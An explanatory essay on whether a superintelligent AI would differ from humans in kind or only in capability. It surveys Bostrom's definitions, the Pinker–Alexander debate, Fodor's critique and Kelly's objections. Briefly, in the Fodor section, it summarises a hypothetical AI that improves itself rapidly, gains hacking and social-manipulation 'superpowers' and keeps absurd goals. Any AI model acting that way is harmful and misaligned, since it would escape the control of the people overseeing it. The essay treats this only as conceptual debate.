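# Superintelligence: a different kind of system or a more capable one?

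## What superintelligence means and what the dispute is about

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually a machine, that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every field. Many people who fear it expect such a system to differ from us in kind, as we differ from chimpanzees. They think it would reason in ways no human could match or follow, and that our future would depend on what it did. Critics answer that intelligence is not a substance that engineers can keep adding to a machine without limit, and that a system able to do more things than we can is just more capable.

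The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the fear in *Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and argued that the fate of humankind would depend in the same way on a superintelligent machine. The comparison is about who controls whose future, which is not quite the same as how two minds differ. On the critics' side, Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, takes up a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that "intelligence" is a "suitcase word". People have packed reasoning, perception, learning, planning and self-awareness into it, and these need not have much to do with one another. Sinha objects to loose language and the hopes and panics it feeds, and one could accept this objection entirely and still expect machines to surpass humans in each of these capacities.

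### The definitions, from 1965 to 2014

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He therefore thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who repeat that remark often leave out this condition, which Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes.

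Good's argument that one machine could design a better one requires less than his definition does. The machine only has to be better than people at designing machines, so a system that was superb at that and hopeless at conversation could start the same loop. No definition can settle whether the loop would keep going or slow down as improvements became harder to find.

The word "superintelligence" in its present sense owes most to Bostrom, who defined it several times over seventeen years. In a paper arguing that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, Bostrom (1997) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His examples included scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill, so a machine that only calculated or proved theorems would not qualify. The intellect could run on anything, including a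 digital computer or cultured brain tissue. The revised definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) also left open whether the intellect would be conscious, and it excluded companies and the scientific community. These can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom did not regard them as intellects, and in many fields they do worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

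Around this time, Bostrom (1998) posted *FAQ*, a list of questions and answers, to a mailing list. It used "greatly outperforms" where the paper had "much smarter than". He may not have meant much by the change, since the paper's revision a few months later kept "smarter", but the later definitions followed the *FAQ*. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) explained "intelligence" as a "panoply of cognitive capacities", including wisdom and social intuition, and described a superintelligence as a general intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains" across all the cognitive fields that matter. The 2014 book defines it as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Later writers usually quote this version, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) do in *Artificial Intelligence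 as Strange Intelligence*.

Read literally, the 2014 definition defines superintelligence by results. It mentions no quantity inside the system, and a system could satisfy it with ten thousand separate skills that had nothing in common. The objection that intelligence is not a substance therefore does not apply to this definition, though it may well apply to arguments that people build with the word.

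The definition leaves someone to decide which domains are "of interest" and how much better "greatly" is. It also compares the machine with "humans", which could mean the best of us or the typical person, whereas Good used the cleverest person and Bostrom's early definition used the best brains. In a lecture, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes a second, weaker wording from the book, which describes intellects that outdo the best current minds "across many very general cognitive domains", and adds that Bostrom concedes it is vague. This wording is weaker because it requires only "many" very general domains, not "virtually all". A machine that surpassed every scientist, engineer and strategist but could not tell when a friend was upset would meet the weaker definition and arguably not the stronger one. Wilks also explains that any such definition has to mention breadth because computers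 have outperformed us in single domains, from arithmetic to chess, for decades.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book describes three forms that a superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter guide for an online reading group on the book, introduces the idea with the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

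A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to Pablo's summary in *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. Bostrom takes this idea seriously because of hardware. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he put electronic components at ten million times the speed of neurons, and the signals between them at about two million times the speed of signals in the brain. These figures for components do not carry over directly to whole minds, but a mind that ran only a thousand times as fast as ours would still do a year of thinking in under nine hours. Wilks objects that speed cannot be enough, because very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody thinks they are superintelligent. That is right about speed alone, but it does not count against speed superintelligence as defined here, because a calculator cannot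 do what a human mind can do.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. It does best on work that its members can split up and do in parallel, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. This definition partly reverses the 1998 paper's position, since Bostrom now allowed a group to count. Today's companies are still excluded, but for a different reason: a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform every existing system, including those companies.

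Bostrom defined quality superintelligence as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively smarter". Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*, another entry in the same wiki, uses "qualitatively much more intelligent", which is no more informative. People have this form in mind when they say that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to chimpanzees. But critics doubt that "smarter" names one definite thing, and neither definition explains what being qualitatively smarter would consist in.

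*Superintelligence 5* reports that, in the chapter, Bostrom describes a quality superintelligence as one that could carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, without necessarily being faster or better at the tasks we can do. He compares this to the gap between other animals and humans, and to the gap between people who lack a certain cognitive capability and people who have it. This at least describes something one could look for, but it differs from his meaning in the 2009 essay, where he put "qualitative" in quotation marks and applied it to better architectures and learning algorithms. The essay's sense concerns how a system works, while the book's concerns what it can do, and a system can meet one without the other. A better algorithm might produce the same results as before on a cheaper computer. A system built much like a human brain, but with far more working memory,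 might solve problems that no human can.

Quality is also harder to measure than the other two. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. It isn't obvious how much sooner a person of ten times the quality would find it, because it is unclear what would be multiplied by ten. Phrases such as "a thousand times smarter" are unclear in the same way unless the speaker means speed or some other quantity with a unit.

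Bostrom thought that the three forms of superintelligence would be good at different tasks directly, but that each could eventually develop the others, so all three could indirectly do the same things. If so, a sufficiently fast but otherwise ordinary human mind could in time bring about whatever a quality superintelligence could, perhaps by building one. People who expect an unbridgeable gap between us and such a system would have to explain why humans, given enough time, could not do the same.

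### Narrow systems, general systems and the ladder

A narrow system performs one task or a small fixed set of tasks, however well. A general system can do, or learn to do, a wide range of tasks, including ones that nobody built it for. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give two examples of narrow systems, the chess computer Deep Blue and a self-driving car. The car could not submit a legal move if someone held a chessboard up to its camera, and no chess program could find its way to city hall.

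Generality comes in degrees. Even a very simple system can reach its goals in some surroundings, and no finite system could reach every goal everywhere. Generality is also different from human-level ability, although people often treat them as the same. Google DeepMind, for instance, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, regards AGI as an abstract notion with no essential tie to humans. He thinks researchers favour the human-level version because it gives them a more concrete target.

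These notions lead to a picture of AI progress as a ladder, with narrow AI at the bottom, human-level AGI in the middle and superintelligence at the top. Bostrom's version, in his 2014 book, has an extra rung. He placed the machines of the day far below the human baseline and imagined them reaching the level of one human, then the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and finally a "strong superintelligence" vastly beyond that.

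A chess program plays better chess than any person, yet it sits on the bottom rung of the ladder, below us, because we can do so much else. A system's place on the ladder therefore depends on both how well it does things and how many things it can do, and nobody has said how to weigh one against the other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the ladder for this sort of reason. They also draw on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant" systems that are far above us in some applications and far below us in others, and so have no natural place on the ladder. Rejecting the ladder does not require rejecting superintelligence, because a machine that did better than every human in every field would satisfy all of the definitions above, even if nobody could rank the minds below it in a single order.

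### Where AI stands in December 2026

Present systems are superhuman in some fields, unreliable in others, and stronger with each generation. Williams (2026) collects some of the evidence in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. This year AI systems have found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. In November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The length of the software tasks that the best systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. This measure counts a task as within reach if the system succeeds half the time, so even the best systems often fail at tasks of that length. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use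 the term "strange intelligence" for the general pattern of great insight alongside mistakes that few humans would make, sometimes within one field.

The US government now uses the word differently. In September 2026, President Trump's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump gave the new term the existing legal definition of AI, which is broad enough to include a spam filter.

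### Two questions

Progress of this kind has changed what many sceptics dispute. Williams describes a "superintelligence perspective", which holds that AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, quickly become far more capable than the most able people at virtually every cognitive task, and then transform the world very fast. He contrasts this with a "responsible" scepticism, which he largely sympathises with and attributes to the psychologist Steven Pinker, among others. These sceptics expect slower improvement, more uneven and less powerful systems, and more gradual social effects, but they do not deny that machines can do what brains do. Williams thinks their best arguments are about the speed and scale of change and do not dispute its direction.

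A sceptic of that sort need not think the concept of superintelligence is confused, which is a different objection. The dispute over "more intelligence" tends to merge two questions. The first is whether the concept makes sense, that is, whether "greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains" describes a possible system clearly enough for people to argue about it and to recognise it if someone built it. The answer depends on how one compares performances and chooses domains. The second is whether such a system would be new in kind, which a coherent concept does not settle. A machine could meet the 2014 definition in full and still do only what a large team of people could also do with enough years, notes and practice. To show that it was new in kind in the sense that the chimpanzee comparison suggests, one would have to find something it could do that humans could not do with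 any amount of extra time, memory or practice.

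## Three claims hidden in "more intelligence"

A person who says that a future machine will have "more intelligence" than we do may mean any of three things. The substance claim is that intelligence is a substance or inner cause that a mind contains in some amount, as a car contains petrol. The single-scale claim is that every mind has a place on one line and that the distances between them are meaningful, so there is an answer to whether a chimpanzee is closer to a mouse or to a person. The no-nearby-ceiling claim is that cognitive performance can rise far above the human level before it reaches a limit.

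The petrol picture suggests all three claims, because one can read off how much is in the tank and can always imagine a bigger tank. But none of them follows from another, and critics who refute one sometimes write as if they had refuted all three. Scientists stopped believing that heat is a fluid, for example, but they went on measuring temperature.

### Heat without a heat fluid

In the late eighteenth century most chemists thought that heat was a fluid, which Antoine Lavoisier named caloric and included in his list of elements. They believed that its particles repelled one another, that it had no detectable weight, and that it could not be created or destroyed. This explained why hot bodies warmed cold ones, since caloric spread out, and why metal expanded in a fire, since the fluid pushed the metal's particles apart. But in 1798 Count Rumford described an experiment at a cannon works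 in Munich, where a blunt borer grinding against brass gave off heat for as long as horses kept the machinery turning. If the heat were a fluid stored in the metal, it should have run out. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much mechanical work it takes to produce a given amount of heat, and over the following decade physicists gave up caloric and began to treat heat as a form of energy.

Thermometers worked as well after this as before. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed his first absolute scale of temperature in 1848, when he still doubted that heat could turn into work. He derived it from Sadi Carnot's theory of engines, which was built on caloric. He revised the scale after accepting Joule's results, and physicists still use a later version of it. So the single-scale claim was true of hotness even though the substance claim was false.

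Gases, metals and people all fit on one temperature scale because heat flow puts them in a consistent order. If A warms B on contact and B warms C, then A warms C. Nothing guarantees that minds can be ordered in a similar way. Putting them on a scale would require a test that consistently ranks any two minds, and the distances between them would also need a meaning. Rejecting the idea of an intelligence fluid therefore leaves open whether minds fit on a scale.

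The substance claim does not imply the single-scale claim either. Even believers in caloric knew that the amount of heat in a body differs from its temperature. In the 1760s Joseph Black found that melting ice absorbs a lot of heat without getting warmer. A lukewarm bath holds more heat than a cup of boiling tea. If intelligence were a fluid, we could rank minds by how much they held, but a mind with more might still think worse than a mind with less.

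Neither claim determines where the limits are. Temperature cannot go below −273.15 °C, but it can go very high, and the centre of the Sun is at about fifteen million degrees. Physicists had to discover this because the idea of a scale does not imply it. Stuffs have limits too, since a cup of tea will dissolve only so much sugar.

### Strength and athletic ability

Some people are stronger than others, but strength isn't a substance they contain more of. Muscle can be weighed, but how much a person can lift also depends on nerves, tendons, bone lengths and technique, and a small weightlifter will often lift more than a big man who has never trained. "Stronger" is still a good word because it describes what someone can do without specifying how their body does it.

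Athletic ability is a looser notion, because it covers running, throwing, jumping and much else. An Olympic decathlete is plainly more athletic than most people, but comparing two decathletes can be much harder. At the 1984 Olympics, Daley Thompson narrowly failed to beat Jürgen Hingsen's world record. The sport's governing body then introduced new scoring tables, under which the same performances put Thompson ahead of Hingsen. So while some comparisons of athletic ability are beyond dispute, others depend on a convention, such as how many points a committee gives for a metre of javelin.

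Sport also helps explain the claim that intelligence has no nearby ceiling. Nobody has beaten Usain Bolt's 9.58 seconds for the 100 metres since 2009, and human sprinters may well be close to their limit, but cars can go much faster. A limit for one kind of body need not apply to another. This matters for intelligence because the evidence of a limit usually comes from a single kind of system.

Machines can also far surpass us when there is no overall scale of ability. Cranes lift more than any person, aircraft fly and submarines stay under water for months. It hardly makes sense to ask whether a crane has more "physical ability" than a submarine, yet each is far past the human limit at its own job. The same could happen in mathematics, persuasion and engineering.

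### Ryle and Gould

The suspicion that intelligence is not a thing inside us has a well-known source in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. He held that "intelligent" describes how a person does something, and he rejected the view that an intelligent act is two events, a hidden piece of thinking and then the act itself. One of his examples was a clown, who trips and tumbles much as a clumsy person does, but on purpose and after long rehearsal. Ryle argued that the audience applauds the clowning it sees, not a second performance inside the clown's head.

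Ryle also had an argument for this. Suppose an act is intelligent only if intelligent planning comes before it. People can plan well or stupidly, so the planning would need earlier intelligent planning, and so on without end, and nobody could ever get started. People must therefore be able to do some things intelligently without planning them first.

He also thought that the word covers many different qualities. In *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever*, the philosopher of psychology Devin Sanchez Curry recalls that Ryle opened his discussion with a long list of ways to be intelligent, such as being methodical, inventive, prudent, witty, observant and cunning. A person can have several of these qualities and lack the rest. Curry concludes that "intelligent" is often accurate but rarely the best word, because a more exact one is nearly always available. The list is also a problem for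 the single-scale claim, since there is no obvious way to measure wit against prudence.

The regress argument counts only against an inner cause that is itself intelligent thinking. It doesn't apply to causes that are not intelligent, such as the firing of neurons or the multiplication of matrices. Ryle compared many words for the mind to "brittle". Calling a pane of glass brittle means that it would shatter if a stone hit it. The pane contains no brittleness-stuff, but it does break easily for reasons a materials scientist can find, involving its atoms and tiny cracks in its surface. Intelligent behaviour might likewise have one main underlying reason, a handful, or thousands. We could learn which only through research, not from the meaning of the word "intelligent".

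The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made a related criticism of intelligence testing in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused testers of two separate errors, reification (turning an abstract concept into a thing) and ranking (arranging complicated variation along a single rising line). These are nearly the same as the substance claim and the single-scale claim.

His main target was the general factor, or g. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and g is a statistical summary of that tendency. Gould thought that Charles Spearman, who introduced g, and many later psychologists had mistaken this summary for a real thing in the head. He pointed out that a statistician can extract a common factor from any set of numbers that rise together. For example, his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average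 distance between galaxies had all gone up over ten years. They would yield a strong common factor that didn't correspond to anything real.

This proves that a common factor need not have a common cause, but it doesn't prove that g has none. The turtle and the galaxies correlate only because time passes. Scores on mental tests correlate across people who take them at the same time, so that correlation needs another explanation. A summary can also be useful when no single thing underlies it. A stock-market index is only an average across companies, but the market did fall in 2008, and people who ignored the index for being an average would have missed the fall.

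### Pinker: a mechanism and not an elixir

Steven Pinker has made this argument against superintelligence most forcefully. Unlike Gould, he defends IQ and g as measures of how people differ. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, June 2022) contains an essay by Pinker, a reply by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and Pinker's answer. Pinker complained that most descriptions of artificial general intelligence are either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical. He defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment".

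He concluded from this definition that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future holds no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets". For example, whether a basketball strategy is intelligent may depend on whether you want to win or throw the game, and on whether you are playing under professional or college rules.

The basketball example shows that a strategy is good or bad only relative to a goal, but it doesn't show that the same is true of the ability to find strategies. A coach who knows how to win under professional rules can usually work out how to win under college rules, and how to lose on purpose without the crowd noticing. If one machine could find good strategies for thousands of goals in thousands of environments, Pinker could say it has thousands of intelligences, and it could still meet Bostrom's definition.

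Pinker compared g to horsepower, a meaningful variable that does not explain how cars move. A month later, as Aaronson reports in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, the writer Sarah Constantin asked why, if Pinker accepts that g measures something real in people, it shouldn't still make sense beyond the highest human level. Pinker replied that g measures differences among humans, within the human range, and is irrelevant to AI. He likened it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars, or a total score in the pentathlon. Cars with better engines tend to have better sound systems too, but nobody designs a car by imagining an enormous overall rating. He also said that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ, we would have had it since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

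This seems right as an argument against using IQ as the scale for all minds, but the horsepower comparison helps the other side more than Pinker may have intended. The steam engines of James Watt's day produced some tens of horsepower, and the largest ship engines now produce more than 100,000. Engineers achieved this without thinking of horsepower as a fluid, and the meaning of "more" was clear. Horsepower applies across that range because it measures the rate at which any engine does work. Statisticians calculate g from the way scores vary in a group of people, so it has no unit that would carry over to a machine. The single-scale claim needs a measure for minds as general as horsepower is for engines, and Pinker's argument leaves open whether one exists.

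Pinker also compared superintelligence to the superpowers of comic books. We can define "superpower" as flight, great strength, X-ray vision and so on, and recognise that Superman has it, but there is no physiology called "superpower" for engineers to scale up. We will have machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, each using its own technology. This is another good argument against the substance claim, but it is less reassuring about machines than it seems, because engineers can put several technologies into one machine. A bomber can fly, carry more than any person could lift and find its targets through cloud, and it is dangerous to the people below whether or not these abilities have a common source.

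Aaronson noticed that Pinker now seemed to grant that we could recognise a superintelligence, and to deny only that anyone could build one. Aaronson called something "coherent" if we could recognise it, so a perpetual motion machine is coherent though impossible, while a square circle is not coherent. He then gave a reason to doubt that human brains are near any physical limit. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and limited energy all kept the brain small, and natural selection did not shape it for algebraic number theory. This is a direct argument for the claim that human intelligence has no ceiling just above it, and it doesn't depend on treating intelligence as a fluid or a scale.

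Pinker, on the other side, argued that the work would be difficult. He pointed to the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s, which are possible in principle but would be very hard to make and of doubtful use. Even driving, he said, was much harder to automate than he had expected, and "everything" includes many tasks like driving. Aaronson answered with an imaginary nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a single device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and ordering food, and asks what could be gained by bundling such different things together. The sceptic would have been wrong about the computer, despite being right that it would be hard to build.

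Pinker made a better argument in reply to Aaronson's thought experiment about an Einstein who runs a thousand times faster. Science depends on experiments, Pinker wrote, and faster thinking doesn't make particle accelerators or clinical trials produce results sooner, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold. This is surely true of medicine and much of physics. But waiting for experiments limits how fast knowledge can grow for humans and machines alike, so it gives no reason to expect machine intelligence to stop near the human level. Even if a machine had to wait for trials to finish, it could be far ahead of us because it designed better experiments or learned more from each result.

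The argument has changed little since then. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling debates a spectator sport, and made his case there instead. He argued that believers in AI doom treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" and extrapolate it from animals to dull humans, to smart humans, to AI and finally to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". Any real intelligent system, he wrote, is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He expanded on the subject in November in the much longer *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the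 Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical letter to the two men in Rand's voice, credits Pinker for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, but marks him down for taking fifty pages to do it.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, tried to answer the September letter without any theory of intelligence. He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, as anyone who isn't splitting hairs can see, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point this intelligence will exceed ours. He said that his argument "requires nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this".

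He is right that it doesn't require the substance claim. It doesn't require a single scale for all minds either, at least at the start. If GPT-6 does at least as well as GPT-3 on every task that anyone cares about, and better on many, then it is more capable, however we weight the tasks. Pinker could accept this without changing his position. Similarly, we can say that a new car is faster, safer and cheaper to run than one from 1976 without believing that cars contain a substance that makes them good.

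The step from comparing GPT models to comparing AI with humans is harder. A series of machines can improve forever without overtaking people at everything. Cars keep getting better, for example, but they still can't climb stairs. A series can also improve by smaller and smaller amounts and level off below us. So besides the comparison between GPT models, Alexander needs the improvement to extend to most of the things people can do, and to continue until it passes human ability.

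On breadth, he asks whether his argument treats intelligence as a "mysterious fluid", and replies with evidence that different abilities tend to rise together in humans, in other animals and across generations of AI models. That supports something like a common scale, or at least progress on a broad front, without requiring intelligence to be a fluid. On the ceiling, he grants that progress will level off eventually but says that nobody has a compelling argument that this will happen at any particular point, including just short of the human level. This is a fair argument from ignorance. It can't show that the ceiling is high, but it weakens any case that relies on a low one. Aaronson's point about the birth canal adds a positive reason to expect that intelligence can rise above the human level.

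Alexander gives a lot of weight to Pinker's forecasting record. The psychologist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two trophies on a table. In his 2022 debate with Pinker, Alexander predicted that bigger models would manage such sums. Pinker replied, in the essay that Aaronson published, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". In 2023 Pinker observed that the AI systems of the time could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could do the trophy sum, and Alexander notes that in 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

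Pinker was therefore very wrong about the models. But his mistakes were about how far a certain kind of mechanism would go, so they bear on the claim that there is no nearby ceiling. They are not evidence that intelligence is a kind of stuff, or that all minds fit on one line. He had already written in 2022 that even if larger models stopped making the blunders, this would not show that they were approaching general intelligence, "whatever that is". This protected his view of the concept from being refuted by better models, but it also made that view useless for predicting what the next model would do.

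So Pinker and Alexander are mostly defending different claims. Pinker rejects the substance claim, which nobody in the exchange holds. He also rejects the single-scale claim, with good arguments against IQ as the scale and weaker ones against any scale at all. On the ceiling, he argues mainly against omniscience, which Alexander doesn't expect and Bostrom's definition doesn't require. The gap between the cleverest human and an omniscient mind is large, and a machine anywhere within it would be enough to justify most of Alexander's fears. Alexander defends a loose version of the single scale and the claim that there is no ceiling nearby. He says that GPT-6 is obviously smarter than GPT-3, but Pinker's position doesn't require him to doubt that.

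Alexander's examples also don't address part of Pinker's case. Proving a theorem about fluid flow takes no laboratory, so the result on Navier–Stokes is little evidence of how quickly a machine could cure a disease, where Pinker's point about observation and experiment matters most. Robbins has her Ayn Rand ask Alexander more bluntly, "Smarter at what?" A believer in superintelligence can answer "at nearly everything", but then has to defend that claim across all those areas, and it will be much easier to defend in some than in others.

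### Fodor's charge against Bostrom

Pinker often criticizes unnamed "doomers", but James Fodor made a more exact accusation against Bostrom's book in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Fodor argued that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses and switches between them as his argument requires. Sometimes it means the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can. Elsewhere it means a measurable quantity along a single dimension, rather like IQ. In the chapter on what a superintelligence would want, it means skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning.

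None of these is the substance claim. The measurable quantity is the single-scale claim under another name, and the other two senses are about what a system can do. Fodor's complaint is that Bostrom needs all of them, because no one sense makes every step of the argument plausible. He set out his own judgements, which he admitted were vague and subjective, in a table:

| Step in Bostrom's argument | If intelligence is all human cognitive abilities | If it is one measurable quantity | If it is skill at prediction and planning |
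| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI improves itself very quickly | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| AI gains every "superpower", such as hacking and social manipulation | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| AI has absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| AI never changes its goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

The charge most weakens the step about self-improvement. Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence I grows as the design effort O put into improving it, divided by the difficulty R of improving it, so dI/dt = O/R. If the system does the work itself, O may be proportional to its intelligence, say O = cI. If R also stays at a constant value k, then dI/dt = (c/k)I, and I grows exponentially. Fodor points out that this requires I to be a single quantity. Yet the system was supposed to be able to do the work because designing AI is one of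 the many human abilities in which a superintelligence surpasses us. If intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, the equation has no single I, but if it is one quantity like IQ, a machine might have a great deal of it and still be useless at designing AI.

A commenter on the essay called the single quantity "a red herring", because an AI could improve itself on several variables at once. The mathematics supports this. Suppose that progress depends on two skills, programming (x) and choosing experiments (y), and that each improves at a rate proportional to the other: dx/dt = ay and dy/dt = bx. Both skills eventually grow exponentially, at the rate √(ab). Runaway growth therefore needs feedback, but the feedback can run between different skills. Whether real skills improve each other strongly enough is an empirical question that can't be settled by either equation.

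Part of the objection still holds, though. Whether growth is exponential depends on the measure. Replacing a score with its logarithm turns an exponential curve into a straight line, and nobody has said which of the two is the right measure of intelligence. A forecast that machine intelligence will rise exponentially is therefore empty until the forecaster says what to measure. A forecast that machines will do a year of today's AI research in a month avoids this problem because it doesn't require a measure of intelligence.

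The book holds up better on the other steps. Bostrom says that if we learned some future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, since it might just have a bundle of tricks for solving IQ questions. This is much the same as Pinker's remark about the 1970s. Bostrom instead goes through particular abilities, such as strategy, hacking and social manipulation, and treats each as something a system might have or lack separately from the others. He also suggests that a system lacking some of them could acquire them if it were good enough at improving itself, so he doesn't assume that skill at planning brings all the others with it.

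Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" in the narrow sense here, and says so openly. Fodor can still object that the machine in the rest of the book has the full range of human abilities, including the ability to ponder moral dilemmas and examine its own desires. He finds it extraordinarily unlikely that a machine with all of those abilities would still have paperclips as its only goal.

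That disagreement is more about motivation than about the meaning of a word. Being able to reason well about morality is different from caring about the conclusion. The same commenter said that people with a deep grasp of literature, a talent for moral philosophy and great social skill have sometimes wanted terrible things. For the objection to work, Fodor would have to show that skill at moral reasoning tends to change what the reasoner wants, and would do so in a machine as well as a person.

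## Comparing minds without a single scale

Pinker argues against using IQ as a scale for machines. If no scale at all covers both people and machines, "smarter than humans" may have no definite meaning. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, drew this conclusion in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which he published on his blog, The Technium.

### The case against a ladder of minds

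Kelly objects to the kind of graph that appears in Bostrom's book, with small animals at one end and geniuses at the other, because it treats intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness in decibels. He compares this view to the old belief in a ladder of life, which biologists have given up. Bacteria, cockroaches and people all come from lineages that have survived for about three billion years, so none of them is "more evolved" than the others. He lists eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and points out that nobody has a measurement for ranking their intelligence. He says a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns. No person could do that, though a squirrel's other mental abilities are much weaker than ours.

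Kelly sees a mind as a mixture of many kinds of thinking, and he expects engineers to add new kinds. Aeroplanes fly with fixed wings and propellers, which no animal does, and he expects machines to think in ways that no animal does either. When a machine solves a problem we couldn't, he thinks it will be more accurate to call it different than smarter, though we'll want to call it smarter.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the argument more precise. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. They argue that for any formula that gives a system an overall score, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different score. They think this holds even if the formula covers every type of task, gives each a weight,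 and penalizes a system for being hopeless at anything important.

They also think human performance is a poor standard for general intelligence. People tend to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, as they did with chess. The tasks we favour are also a small and self-serving selection. We can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and we would achieve very little in the deep sea. A dolphin would be wrong to judge our intelligence by how we did there, just as we would be wrong to judge a self-driving car by how well it plays chess.

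How serious this problem is depends partly on whether abilities rise together. If the better system at one task were always better at the rest, Models X and Y would at least give the same order. But even if abilities don't rise together, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that every overall score is arbitrary, "smarter than humans" could still be meaningful.

### Better at everything

Kelly makes a prediction that doesn't depend on an overall score. He accepts that machines will exceed us in many dimensions, but says that no single machine will be better than us at everything we do. Similarly, industrial machines as a class can outrun and outlift us, but no single one beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly's prediction might be wrong, and a machine that came to beat people at every task would disprove it.

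Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence, which refers to "virtually all domains of interest", can be read in terms of dominance. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task considered and better on some. To check for dominance, we only need to compare the systems on each task, without deciding how much mathematics matters relative to tact.

Bostrom seems to have been content to compare minds without a single scale. In a review of his book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis accused him of assuming that intelligence has a well-defined, one-dimensional value. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, points to a note in which Bostrom says that one could use a "cognitive ability profile" instead. Such a profile lists a system's performance levels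 across many tasks.

Here are three invented profiles. The scores for people are the best that any human has achieved at each task.

| | Proving theorems | Programming | Designing drugs | Reading people's feelings | Plain average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best humans | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| System A | 12 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 11.75 |
| System B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 17 |

System A dominates the best humans. System B doesn't, because it is worse than they are at reading feelings. Neither system dominates the other, so dominance can't rank A against B, as it can't rank Kelly's parrot against the octopus. Most pairs of minds may have no ranking, but a machine could still rank above all humans.

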